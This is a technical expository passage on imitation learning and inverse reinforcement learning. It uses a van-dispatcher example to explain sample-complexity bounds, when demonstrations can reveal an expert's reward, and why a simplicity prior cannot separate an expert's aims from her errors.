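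Standard B is the true one, and the dispatcher always sends the message that both standards accept. The policy for A gives that message a probability of 1/20 and the policy for B gives it 1/21, so maximum likelihood picks A. Each further demonstration strengthens this error, and after 100 the log is about 131 times as probable under A's policy as under B's. The software then sends a random message from A's list and is right 5 per cent of the time. The firm could have been right every time, even with an empty log, by sending the one message that satisfies both standards.

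The second way allows every policy that meets at least one standard on the list. Suppose the strict standard accepts only formal messages, the lenient one accepts casual messages too, and the dispatcher always writes formally. A policy that writes formally to the customers in the log and casually to everyone else fits the log perfectly, so maximum likelihood does not rule it out. If the strict standard is true, that policy fails with every new type of customer. In practice, a neural network's built-in biases would probably carry the formal style over to new customers, but maximizing likelihood does not guarantee this.

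### A learner that hedges between standards

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose gives every standard on the list a weight of one. For each new question, it gives the answer with the most weight behind it, adding up the standards that accept that answer. It then sees the expert's answer, but never finds out whether its own was right. It updates the weights as follows:

- A standard that rejects the expert's answer drops to zero.
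- A standard that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's doubles in weight.
- All other weights stay the same.

The total weight never rises. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the standards that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the expert's. The first group's weight drops to zero and the second group's doubles, so the doubling adds no more than the first group loses. The true standard's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of standards.

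With 1,000 standards, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, however long the sequence and however many answers are acceptable. The doubling is essential to this bound. Joshi and colleagues construct a list of 1,000 standards on which a learner that only eliminates standards, and otherwise follows the majority vote, makes at least 499 mistakes.

To turn this into a policy, the learner goes through m examples once, saving a copy of itself before each one. It then picks one of these copies at random to answer each new question. Averaged over possible logs, the chance of a mistake is at most 9/m, so 180 examples are enough to bring it down to 5 per cent. Guaranteeing that error rate with 95 per cent confidence takes a few thousand examples under the general theorem, which has larger constants. In both cases, the count grows with 1/ε and with the logarithm of the number of standards.

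The method is not yet practical for fine-tuning a language model. A direct implementation stores a weight for every standard. If each possible setting of a scoring network with a billion 32-bit parameters were a standard, there would be up to 2 to the power of 32 billion weights, and the guarantee would allow up to 32 billion mistakes. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem.

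### Imperfect experts and second answers

If the expert sometimes gives bad answers, the learner can no longer eliminate a standard just because it rejects one of the expert's answers. Joshi and colleagues use gentler updates for this case, and the count gains a term of order Δ/ε², where Δ is the expert's average shortfall from the best possible reward. This term adds little if the shortfall is no larger than the tolerance ε. If the expert's quality is unknown, the count is of order 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes four times as many examples.

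*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that no learner limited to one answer can avoid this in the worst case. A learner scored on the better of two answers needs only order 1/ε examples, however bad the expert is.

Their argument uses one question with two possible answers, a and b, only one of which is right. The expert gives the right answer with probability ½ + 2ε, which is 60 per cent when ε = 0.05. A learner that tosses a coin is right half the time and falls short of the expert by 2ε, twice the tolerance, so it has to work out which answer she favours. At ε = 0.05, counting her answers identifies the favourite with 95 per cent confidence after about 65 examples. At ε = 0.005, she is right only 51 per cent of the time, and the same confidence takes about 6,800 examples. A learner allowed to give two answers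 can give both and always be right without any examples.

With more questions and more possible answers, the learner still has to make sure its short list includes a good answer. But this is a coverage problem, like the missing table entries in behaviour cloning, and the error from such gaps shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

For N possible rewards and k answers, with k at least two, Chakraborty and Ma prove that the following number of examples is enough:

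(3 ln N/ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1)/ε.

With 1,000 rewards, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, two answers require (29.9 + 9.0 + 1)/0.05, or 798 examples. Ten answers reduce the first term to 9 and the total to 380. Further answers help less, because the other two terms alone account for 200 examples.

| Answers allowed | One reward, fixed in advance | All 1,000 rewards at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 798 | 1,213 |
| 10 | 380 | 795 |
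| 100 | 290 | 705 |

For a single answer from an expert of unknown quality, Joshi and colleagues' corresponding theorem gives around a million demonstrations. Most of the difference comes from looser constants, because going from 1/ε² to 1/ε accounts for a factor of only 20 at this tolerance.

The last column is for a stricter test, in which the policy must be close to the expert under all 1,000 rewards at once. A firm needs this if it will choose its reward only after seeing the log. The middle column assumes that the true reward is fixed before anyone collects the data, although the learner never sees it. For each possible reward, the learner then has a 5 per cent chance of drawing an unlucky log, but the unlucky logs may differ from one reward to another. Chakraborty and Ma meet the stricter test by cutting the permitted chance of failure for each reward to 0.05/1,000. That adds 3 ln(1,000)/ε,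 or about 415 examples, whatever the number of answers. Their simplified formula, which ignores k, gives 1,605. They also prove that when ε is small compared with 1/k, the count must grow with the full logarithm of N, whatever the method.

A second answer is useful only if someone can pick the better one. A customer can choose between two draft replies, and a test suite can show which of two programs is better. But a firm that sends two vans to every call pays for an extra trip. The comparison also favours the learner, because it compares the best of the learner's several answers with the expert's only answer. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much of the gain would remain with an unreliable judge.

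### What knowing the environment saves

The game and the feature-matching method assume the learner can work out where any policy would lead. For long chains of decisions, this knowledge can replace some demonstrations. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* how it reduces the performance gap from behaviour cloning's SH²/N to order SH^(3/2)/N. Here S is the number of situations and N is the number of trajectories from a consistent expert.

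A learner that knows how the environment responds can copy the expert wherever the log shows her choice and simulate as many new shifts as it needs. The simulation fails only in shifts that reach a situation missing from the log, which make up at most about St/N of all shifts by decision t. For those shifts alone, the learner has to estimate from the log where the expert would have ended up. In the unfamiliar situations, it then chooses actions that bring its overall pattern of situations back towards hers. Estimating how often each of S situations occurs from N trajectories normally gives an error of order √(S/N). Because only a share St/N of the shifts needs estimating, the error shrinks by a factor of √(St/N), to S√t/N. Summing over the H decisions in a shift gives SH^(3/2)/N.

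For the earlier task with 100 situations, 50 decisions and a tolerance of 2.5 points, the number of trajectories needed falls from 100,000 to about 14,000, ignoring constants. The saving is a factor of √H, about seven here, so it grows with the length of the task.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on H^(3/2) in general. In their hard case, the expert seldom reaches a fork where her choice depends on the time step. At any given time step, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of the N trajectories shows her choice. When none does, the learner cannot work out what she would have chosen, even if it can simulate the fork perfectly.

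If the expert is optimal for the true reward, that example becomes easier, and the gap grows roughly in proportion to H. When the learner doesn't know the environment, the expert's optimality doesn't help in the worst case. The 2021 paper left open whether the improvement extends to every environment the learner knows.

Demonstrations are a poor source of knowledge about how the environment responds to actions. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate those responses from the expert's own trajectories, but the leading term of their count is S³A/(8ε³), where S is the number of situations and A is the number of actions. With 100 situations, four actions and ε = 0.05, that is four billion trajectories, and a logarithm in the formula raises the count further. A firm would do better to build a simulator or let the software practise.

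Some environments require far fewer demonstrations than the general bound suggests. With a single expert trajectory of 1,000 steps, methods that match the expert's pattern of situations and actions can nearly equal her performance in simulated walking and running, while behaviour cloning cannot. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, attribute this to how a wrong move in these tasks leads to a state with no reward and no way out, such as lying on the ground. A learner that accounts for this has to stay upright to match the expert's later positions, so the later part of her trajectory shows it what to do in earlier situations missing from the demonstration.

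Xu and colleagues prove that, for a class of environments built on this pattern, the gap is at most of order one point, however long the task. Some loss can remain at the last decision because no later positions follow to guide it. The advantage disappears when the situations are unconnected and each shift stays in the one where it began. Later positions then contain no information about earlier choices, and the worst-case gap for the same method grows in proportion to H.

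## Testing whether demonstrations can reveal the expert's reward

The firm needs the dispatcher's reward function to predict her choices once conditions change. Suppose its log is unlimited, so it knows exactly how often she takes each action in each situation. A short log or a fallible expert would add errors to any uncertainty about her reward function that remains even then.

### A perfect expert

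If the dispatcher always picks an action with the highest long-run value, a reward function that gives the same reward for everything fits her log, because it makes every action optimal. So does one that gives a point for doing whatever she does and nothing for anything else. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and called the size of this set a key issue. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives an algorithm a single answer, but under the expert's own reward, her policy may well beat the alternatives by only a little.

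The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the data and the assumed model of the expert. Lazzati and Metelli write it out for several models. For a perfect expert, it contains every reward under which her policy earns the maximum. The set is larger if she may fall short of the maximum by up to t points. For a softmax expert, it contains only the rewards that produce her exact choice frequencies. When the firm has several sources of information, the feasible set is the overlap of the sets for each source, so extra data either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged.

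A softmax expert reveals more than a perfect one because the frequency of her mistakes shows how much worse the other options are. A perfect expert who always sends van 1 shows only that van 1 is at least as good as the others. If a softmax expert with λ = 2 chooses van 1 73 times for every 27 times she chooses van 2, then sending van 1 earns two points more in the long run.

### What a softmax expert reveals

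To separate the reward from the rest of the long-run value Q, write f(s, a) for the reward, T(s' | s, a) for the probability that action a in situation s leads to s', and γ for the discount factor. Let V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ) be the value of being in situation s, with the sum over the available actions b. The softmax rule then becomes

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), with Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s').

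Solving for the reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s') + V(s).

If the firm knows λ, γ and the transition probabilities, the only unknown on the right-hand side is V. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not constrain V. If V is replaced with any function v, the formula gives a reward for which π is the softmax expert's policy and v is its value function. Every reward that fits the policy has this form.

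The ambiguity is therefore one free number per situation. With 100 situations and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each situation add up to one, so the policy gives only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 free. If the firm doesn't know λ, the overall scale of the reward is also undetermined.

Economists had reached this result earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar derived the exact degree of underidentification for models of people who make a sequence of choices. In these models, the decision-maker always takes the best option, but which option is best depends partly on a momentary reason that the analyst cannot see. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026), Kang proves that, with the usual assumption about these hidden reasons, the economists' model and the softmax expert produce identical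 choice probabilities. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a log of choices whether an expert errs or has hidden reasons of this sort.

The theorem still applies to more sophisticated algorithms. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known method, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's and is meant to split the classifier's score into a reward and a correction for future value. Kang shows that even if training succeeds perfectly, the score is log π(a | s), which the firm could have read from the logged decisions. Splitting the score correctly requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only on the situation and that actions have deterministic outcomes.

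### Two rewards behind one policy

Suppose the dispatcher has one van, which is on either the north bank of a river (state A) or the south bank (state B). Every hour she either keeps it where it is or sends it across. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the log, she keeps the van in place 80 per cent of the time when it is in A and 50 per cent of the time when it is in B. The table gives the formula's rewards for two choices of v, each written with the value of A first.

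| Situation and action | v = (0, 0) | v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Move from A | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| Stay in B | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Move from B | −0.69 | 9.31 |

The right-hand column works like a deposit on the south bank. Sending the van there loses an extra 9 points, each hour it stays there adds 1 extra point, and bringing it back returns 10. Getting 10 points back an hour later is worth 9 now, so the deposit cancels out and doesn't affect any decision. Under both rewards, she stays in A 80 per cent of the time and in B half the time.

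This kind of change to a reward is called potential shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that adding any difference in "potential" between the old state and the new one to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They also showed that any other addition may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

The two rewards also give the same comparisons between policies. If the van starts in A, keeping it there for good beats sending it across every hour by 9.5 points under either reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves the general result. The logarithm of the expert's policy, the left-hand column here, can replace her unknown reward when comparing two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount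 factor stay the same.

Now suppose the southbound lane of the bridge closes, and a van sent from A comes back to A an hour later. The van ends up in A whether the dispatcher sends it or keeps it, so only the immediate rewards affect her choice there. Under the reward without the deposit, she still keeps the van in A 80 per cent of the time. Under the reward with the deposit, sending the van would lose her another 9 points even though it never crosses, so she keeps it there 99.997 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited log from the open bridge could not be used to tell which forecast is right.

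### Watching the expert in a second environment

The obvious remedy is to watch her while the lane is closed. If v is the value function behind her behaviour with the bridge open, the odds that she keeps the van in A when it closes are

4 × exp(0.9 (v(B) − v(A))).

If she stays 90 per cent of the time, the odds of staying are 9 to 1, and v(B) − v(A) must be 0.90. The reward is then fixed except for a constant added to every entry, which never affects a choice.

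Cao and colleagues proved that two environments suffice if they differ enough, but their condition was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Since both environments share one reward, the formula for f must give the same answer in each. This yields one equation for each situation and action, with the two value functions as unknowns. The coefficient matrix has a block I − γT for each action in each environment, where I is the identity matrix. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent rows, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of situations. The matrix for the van is as follows.

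| | A, bridge open | B, bridge open | A, lane closed | B, lane closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Move from A | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Move from B | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The last row is ten times the second minus nine times the first, so it doesn't increase the rank. The other three rows are independent, which makes the rank 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the test is passed.

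The test needs only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a firm can run it before collecting any demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues ran it on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 situations and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. The reward was also identifiable on a grid of 100 cells when the two environments differed only in how often a move had an unintended result.

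Passing the rank test may not be enough to identify the reward in practice. Suppose the southbound crossing fails only once in a hundred attempts. The rank is still 3, but the two rewards in the example now predict that she stays in A 80 and 81 per cent of the time, so a small error in measuring her behaviour would make them impossible to tell apart. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of how well conditioned the equations are. Errors in the transition probabilities can also make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test that allows for these errors.

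The guarantee also assumes that an action earns the same reward in both environments. This assumption would fail if the dispatcher's reward came from reaching the south bank, since a van that turns back never earns it. Her behaviour in B offers a partial check. If the rewards are the same in both environments and she stays in A 90 per cent of the time with the lane closed, she should stay in B about 55 per cent of the time. Any other figure would show that some assumption is wrong. But the check uses a redundant row that does not involve moving from A, so it would miss a change in the reward for that action, which is the reward most likely to have changed.

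The second environment can have the same roads as the first and differ only in how much the expert cares about the future. That difference can be enough to identify her reward, and in the van example it is. The end of an episode can also help. At the last decision of a shift, the dispatcher has no future left to value, so the firm can infer the immediate rewards directly from her choices if it knows what the final position is worth to her. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward that stays the same throughout an episode is often identifiable this way, and in the van example an episode of two decisions starting in A is long enough. However, a dispatcher who thinks about where the vans will be tomorrow morning does not treat the last call as the end, and the firm would have to know how much she cares about tomorrow's positions.

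The environment can also include other people. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds, such as rangers choosing patrols and poachers reacting to them. They construct games in which, if the leader keeps to one fixed strategy, no method has more than a 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy within a certain distance of the best, however many responses the leader records. They address this by having the leader vary its strategy while it is learning.

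### Using assumptions where a second environment is missing

Often the firm has only one log. Economists then usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst takes its cost as given. Kang proves that fixing the anchor's reward determines all the other rewards, and describes this as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent.

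The choice of anchor does not affect which preferences the model can fit, but it does affect forecasts for a changed environment. In the van example, if the firm sets the reward for staying to zero on both banks, the model predicts that the dispatcher will stay in A 99.6 per cent of the time when the lane closes. If the firm instead sets the reward for moving to zero, the prediction is 72 per cent. Both choices fit the original log perfectly. The firm can rely on an anchor for these forecasts only if it knows the reward of that action, for instance from an invoice.

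It may be easier to defend an assumption about the shape of the reward. If an hour on each bank has its own value and a crossing carries the same penalty in either direction, the original log fixes the reward up to a constant. An hour in A is then worth 0.55 points more than an hour in B, the crossing penalty is 0.69 points, and the dispatcher would keep the van in A two-thirds of the time with the lane closed. No log from the open bridge could contradict this assumption, because every pair of staying frequencies has a crossing penalty that fits it. The log does rule out the simpler assumption that only the van's location matters. Under that assumption, staying in A 80 per cent of the time would mean A is more valuable than B, but staying in B half the time would mean they are equally valuable.

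Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They apply it to a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level that changes regardless of what the firm does. With 400 situations, observing the firm under two levels of volatility gives a rank of 552, below the required 799. When they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the rank reaches its maximum of 803 and the reward is identified exactly. This includes its additive constant, because no weighted sum of those three features equals a nonzero constant in every situation.

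The theorem requires that no feature be a combination of the others, so assuming a short list of features still doesn't distinguish "nearest" from "cheapest" under the flat rate.

The firm can also make a weaker assumption and accept a range of answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that the data pin down only a narrow set of "what if" predictions, and they derive bounds for the others that tighten as the analyst adds mild restrictions. In the van example, suppose the firm assumes only that the reward for crossing is never higher than the reward for staying put. With the lane closed, the dispatcher would then stay in A between 50 and 80 per cent of the time. The best single forecast under Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule is 65 per cent, which can be off by at most 15 points. That will be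 accurate enough for some decisions.

### What no number of experts can reveal

Some parts of a reward can't be identified however many environments the firm observes. Suppose the dispatcher's decisions depend on the weather. Adding ten points to every action on rainy days would not change her choices, since she gets the points whatever she does and can't make it rain. This is true however often it rains in the city. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the situation includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, including the expert's actions, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant. Demand, fuel prices and share prices are often modelled this way, so the reward can't be fully identified in many practical problems.

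This ambiguity usually matters little, because the firm can predict what she does in the rain without knowing whether she likes it. It would matter if the firm wanted to know how much to pay her for working on wet days.

Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for predicting behaviour in a new environment without knowing the exact reward. It requires every reward that fits the observed experts to produce the same behaviour there. To check this, they add the new environment's equations to the matrix, along with its |S| unknown values. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations only determine those values, and watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. If the rank rises by more than |S|, some rewards that fit the old data would produce different behaviour in the new environment.

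Observing only the open bridge gives no equations, so the rank is zero. Adding the closed lane raises the rank to 3, one more than the number of situations, which is why the forecasts of 80 and 99.997 per cent can both fit the log.

The condition often holds even when the reward cannot be fully identified. In the investment model, observing the firm at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict its behaviour at 0.6, even without the three features. In another test, an agent crossed a grid while a random wind pushed it. Four experts, each facing a different mix of winds, were enough to predict behaviour under any other mix, and more experts added nothing. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions, but they do not prove it.

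In economics, *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) makes the same distinction, stressing that data can identify some of a model's predictions without identifying the model itself. Van der Laan and colleagues show that if an agent loses some of its actions and the remaining ones still lead where they did before, every reward that fits the original behaviour predicts the same new behaviour. So if the repair firm sells one of its four vans, an unlimited log of a softmax dispatcher's decisions is enough to predict how she would use the other three. The effect of a closed lane is harder to predict because an action is still available but now leads somewhere else.

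### Matching the ambiguity to the use

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* classifies the changes to a reward that cannot be detected from different kinds of data, and compares them with the changes that don't matter for different uses of the reward. A data source is good enough for a use if every change that cannot be detected from the data doesn't matter for that use.

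In this classification, a reward can also depend on the outcome of an action, which allows an ambiguity called redistribution. Suppose calling a courier is equally likely to lead to an early or a late arrival. Adding five points to the reward for an early arrival and subtracting five from the reward for a late one leaves the average reward unchanged, so the dispatcher's choices stay the same. The table shows the effect of each change, assuming the discount factor stays fixed.

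| Undetected change to the reward | Finding the best policy, same environment | Predicting a softmax expert, same environment | Finding the best policy after transitions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping, with the deposit charged on arrival | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Redistribution between outcomes of an action | harmless | harmless | can be harmful |
| Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | harmless | harmful unless λ changes too | harmless |
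| Any change that keeps the same best actions | harmless | can be harmful | can be harmful |
| New values for transitions the expert cannot reach | harmless | harmless | harmful if they become reachable |

Even unlimited demonstrations from a softmax expert with known λ can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping, redistribution or the values of unreachable transitions. Demonstrations from a perfect expert can't distinguish between any rewards that have the same best actions. Either kind of demonstration is enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but not after the transitions change.

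The first row of the table differs from the van example, where a deposit changed the forecast, because the dispatcher pays at a different point. In the table, she pays only when the van arrives on the south bank, so a van that turns back costs her nothing extra, and both rewards predict that she stays in A 80 per cent of the time. In the example, the reward depended only on the situation and the action, so she paid for each attempt, even if the van turned back. With the bridge open, every attempt succeeds, so we cannot tell from the log whether she is paying for the attempt or for the arrival.

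The paper proves that, for any action whose outcome probabilities change, redistribution can give the action any average reward in the new environment without affecting behaviour in the old one. For example, the log from the open bridge places no limit on the reward for setting out from A and ending up back in A, since that never happened. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome. An engineer who knows that rewards depend only on the situation and the action can rule out redistribution, but still has to deal with the free number for each situation.

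Combining sources of data reduces the ambiguity only when each reveals changes that the other misses. The paper finds that most common sources miss similar changes within a single environment, although some comparisons between outcomes reveal more than demonstrations do. It recommends using data from several environments instead.

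## Estimating the reward from limited data and a fallible expert

A firm that wants to estimate the dispatcher's reward function has data from a few hundred shifts and can only guess how her mistakes arise. Recording more shifts would address the shortage of data, but the firm still couldn't tell from them which of her choices were mistakes.

### Fitting weights until the totals agree

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, starts, like apprenticeship learning, from a reward that is a weighted sum of features and a log that gives the dispatcher's average total for each feature. Many policies share those averages, and the method picks the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy, because a less random policy would build in habits for which the log gives no evidence. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice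 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review the method alongside its counterpart in economics. They explain that the most random policy is that of a softmax expert, and that the same calculation gives her reward weights.

A computer finds the weights by starting with a guess and correcting it. It works backwards from the end of the shift to find how a softmax expert with those weights would act, then forwards to predict her average totals. If it predicts more waiting than the log contains, for example, it raises the penalty on waiting. It repeats these steps until every predicted total matches the log.

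Suppose that on every call the dispatcher chooses between a near van and one that takes ten minutes longer, and she sends the further van on 20 per cent of calls. The average extra wait is then two minutes. With λ = 1 and a guessed penalty of 0.1 points a minute, the model predicts an average of 2.7 minutes. Raising the penalty to 0.139 points a minute brings the prediction down to two minutes.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had held back.

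### How fast the error shrinks

In the example, the standard error of the estimated penalty after n calls is about 0.25/√n, which is 0.025 after 100 calls and 0.0125 after 400. The squared error is 1/(16n). The 16 is the variance of the extra wait from call to call. It is also the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the penalty moves away from its best value.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of the example's result for rewards with d weights. They multiply each squared error by the curvature in its direction, which turns the example's 1/(16n) into 1/n. If each action has only one possible outcome and the expert is a softmax expert with a reward of the assumed form, the weighted error is of order λd/n once n is large enough. Earlier guarantees for this kind of fitting shrank only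 as 1/√n, so halving the bound took four times as many trajectories instead of twice.

No method can do much better. Even if the learner already knows the true weights to within an arbitrarily small margin, any estimate has at least a 50% chance of an error of order λd/n for some weights within that margin, once n is large.

Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Matching the totals gives the same answer when outcomes are certain or data is unlimited, but the two methods differ when the log is finite and outcomes are partly luck. If the logged shifts happened to have few traffic jams, the waiting totals are low for a reason unrelated to the dispatcher's aims, and matching them attributes some of that luck to her. Maximum likelihood avoids this because it uses only her choices, but its loss may have several local minima, and an optimizer can settle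 in the wrong one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical algorithm avoids both problems.

The curvature of the loss also distinguishes a short log from an uninformative one. If every kilometre costs 50 pence, a penalty of one point per kilometre predicts the same choices as a penalty of two points per pound. Shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the loss, so the loss is flat in that direction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when the difference between them lies in a flat direction, and that the flat directions are the same whatever the true weights are. This lets an engineer who knows the features and the environment find the flat directions before collecting any demonstrations, much as the rank test does for unrestricted rewards.

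The likelihood can also be nearly flat in some direction. Suppose one call in a hundred involves a £6 toll that makes the dispatcher equally likely to choose either of two vans, and the firm already knows how she values distance. The standard error of her penalty per pound of toll is then about 3.3/√n, where n is the number of calls. It would be 0.33/√n if every call involved the toll, so the firm needs a hundred times as many calls to reach the same accuracy when the toll is rare. The curvature-weighted error is 1/n in both cases because the weighting discounts errors in directions where the log contains little information. A firm that cares about the toll should therefore divide the guaranteed error by the smallest curvature to bound the error in the penalty itself.

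### When a reward takes fewer demonstrations than a policy

Behaviour cloning has an error of the same order, d/n, when the policy itself has d adjustable weights of a suitable form. Which method needs less data therefore depends on whether the expert's reward or her policy can be described with fewer numbers. With 100 situations and four actions, a table of softmax choices has 300 free numbers. If her reward has only three weights, estimating it takes roughly a hundredth as many trajectories as cloning her policy, ignoring constants, provided the firm also knows how the environment responds to each action.

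Cloning can also do better than inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the dispatcher sends the vans in strict rotation because the drivers once complained of unfairness. This rule is simple, so cloning learns it quickly. But no weights on waiting, distance and overtime produce it, so inverse reinforcement learning settles on the closest policy those features allow, and more data doesn't correct the error.

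Some logs omit the actions. A roadside video, for example, shows how a car moves but not what the driver does with the pedals. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies learners that see only the features of what the expert did. For a broad class of environments, order W²H²/ε² recorded readings are enough to come within ε of the expert, where W limits the size of the reward weights and H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Even with unlimited recordings, the learner also needs at least order dH²/ε² interactions with the environment to find out which actions produce those features. Cloning needs no such interactions because its log contains the actions.

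Estimating the whole feasible reward set takes far more queries than picking out one reward or one policy, as the counts above do. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved in 2023 that in the worst case it takes at least order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² queries, where H is the horizon, S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, δ is the permitted probability of failure and ε is the permitted distance between the estimated set and the true one. Each query shows where one action leads and what the expert would do. For 100 situations and four actions, the factor S²A is already 40,000, before multiplying by H³/ε². The count is high because the feasible set depends on where every action leads, including actions the expert never takes.

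### Any aim fits with a suitable story about errors

Everything so far assumes a known rule, such as softmax, that connects the dispatcher's aims with her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn from a log without knowing the rule. They split behaviour into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the expert's skill, bias and confusion. The log shows only the policy that p produces from R.

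For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. The table shows four pairs of planner and reward function that fit a dispatcher who always sends the nearest van.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Short waits | Takes the action that serves her aim best |
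| Long waits | Takes the action that serves her aim worst |
| Nothing | Sends the nearest van whatever her aim is |
| A point each time she sends the nearest van | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Observing the expert in a second environment doesn't help here, though it often could in the previous section, because the planner can be wrong in the new environment too. A dispatcher who wants long waits but always picks the worst action for that purpose looks like a competent dispatcher who wants short waits, whichever bridges are closed. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the observer already knows the expert's policy in every situation, and even then the reward remains ambiguous.

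The firm can still predict her choices, since all four pairs predict the same ones. But if it wants software that serves her aims better than she does, the software should shorten the waits further under the first pair and lengthen them under the second. If the firm has no idea which reward is right, then for any policy it adopts, some reward function makes the loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

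### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The obvious objection is that the last three rows of the table are contrived. Scientists deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach using the most general measure of simplicity they know, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Any pair of planner and reward that fits the log generates the dispatcher's policy when the planner is given the reward. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Adding a line to that shortest program that makes it follow the policy whatever the reward gives the third row of the table, which is close to the minimum length. The fourth row also adds only a line or two. A preference for short programs therefore favours explanations in which she has no aims,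 or in which her only aim is to do exactly what she does.

A realistic account of a person's aims and errors is probably much longer, because it has to specify each bias and its size. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support mainly by citing how much people disagree about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory.

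The argument about reversed aims does not depend on that conjecture. Adding one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the program by a few characters at most. The program may even get shorter, since "minimise" is as short a word as "maximise". This assumes a programming language in which a minus sign takes few characters, as it does in every language in ordinary use.

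Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length still leaves the contrived pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the last two rows of the table, but an explanation that uses one of them for half the situations and the other for the rest still meets the requirement.

### Bringing in assumptions about the expert

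People often agree when they judge each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable aim or a likely mistake, and that a machine needs some of these assumptions too.

One approach is to assume a particular form of error. The softmax rule is the usual choice, but researchers have also modeled people who plan only a few steps ahead or give too much weight to the present. With such a model, an algorithm can infer a person's biases and preferences together. The assumption rules out the reversed pair, in which a dispatcher always does the opposite of what she wants.

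A firm could also learn the planner from tasks whose aims it knows. It might give the dispatcher practice calls and tell her to minimise waiting and nothing else. Any departure from the best choice then shows how she errs, and the firm can apply what it learns to her real log. This works only if she adopts the stated aim and makes the same kinds of mistake when she pursues her own.

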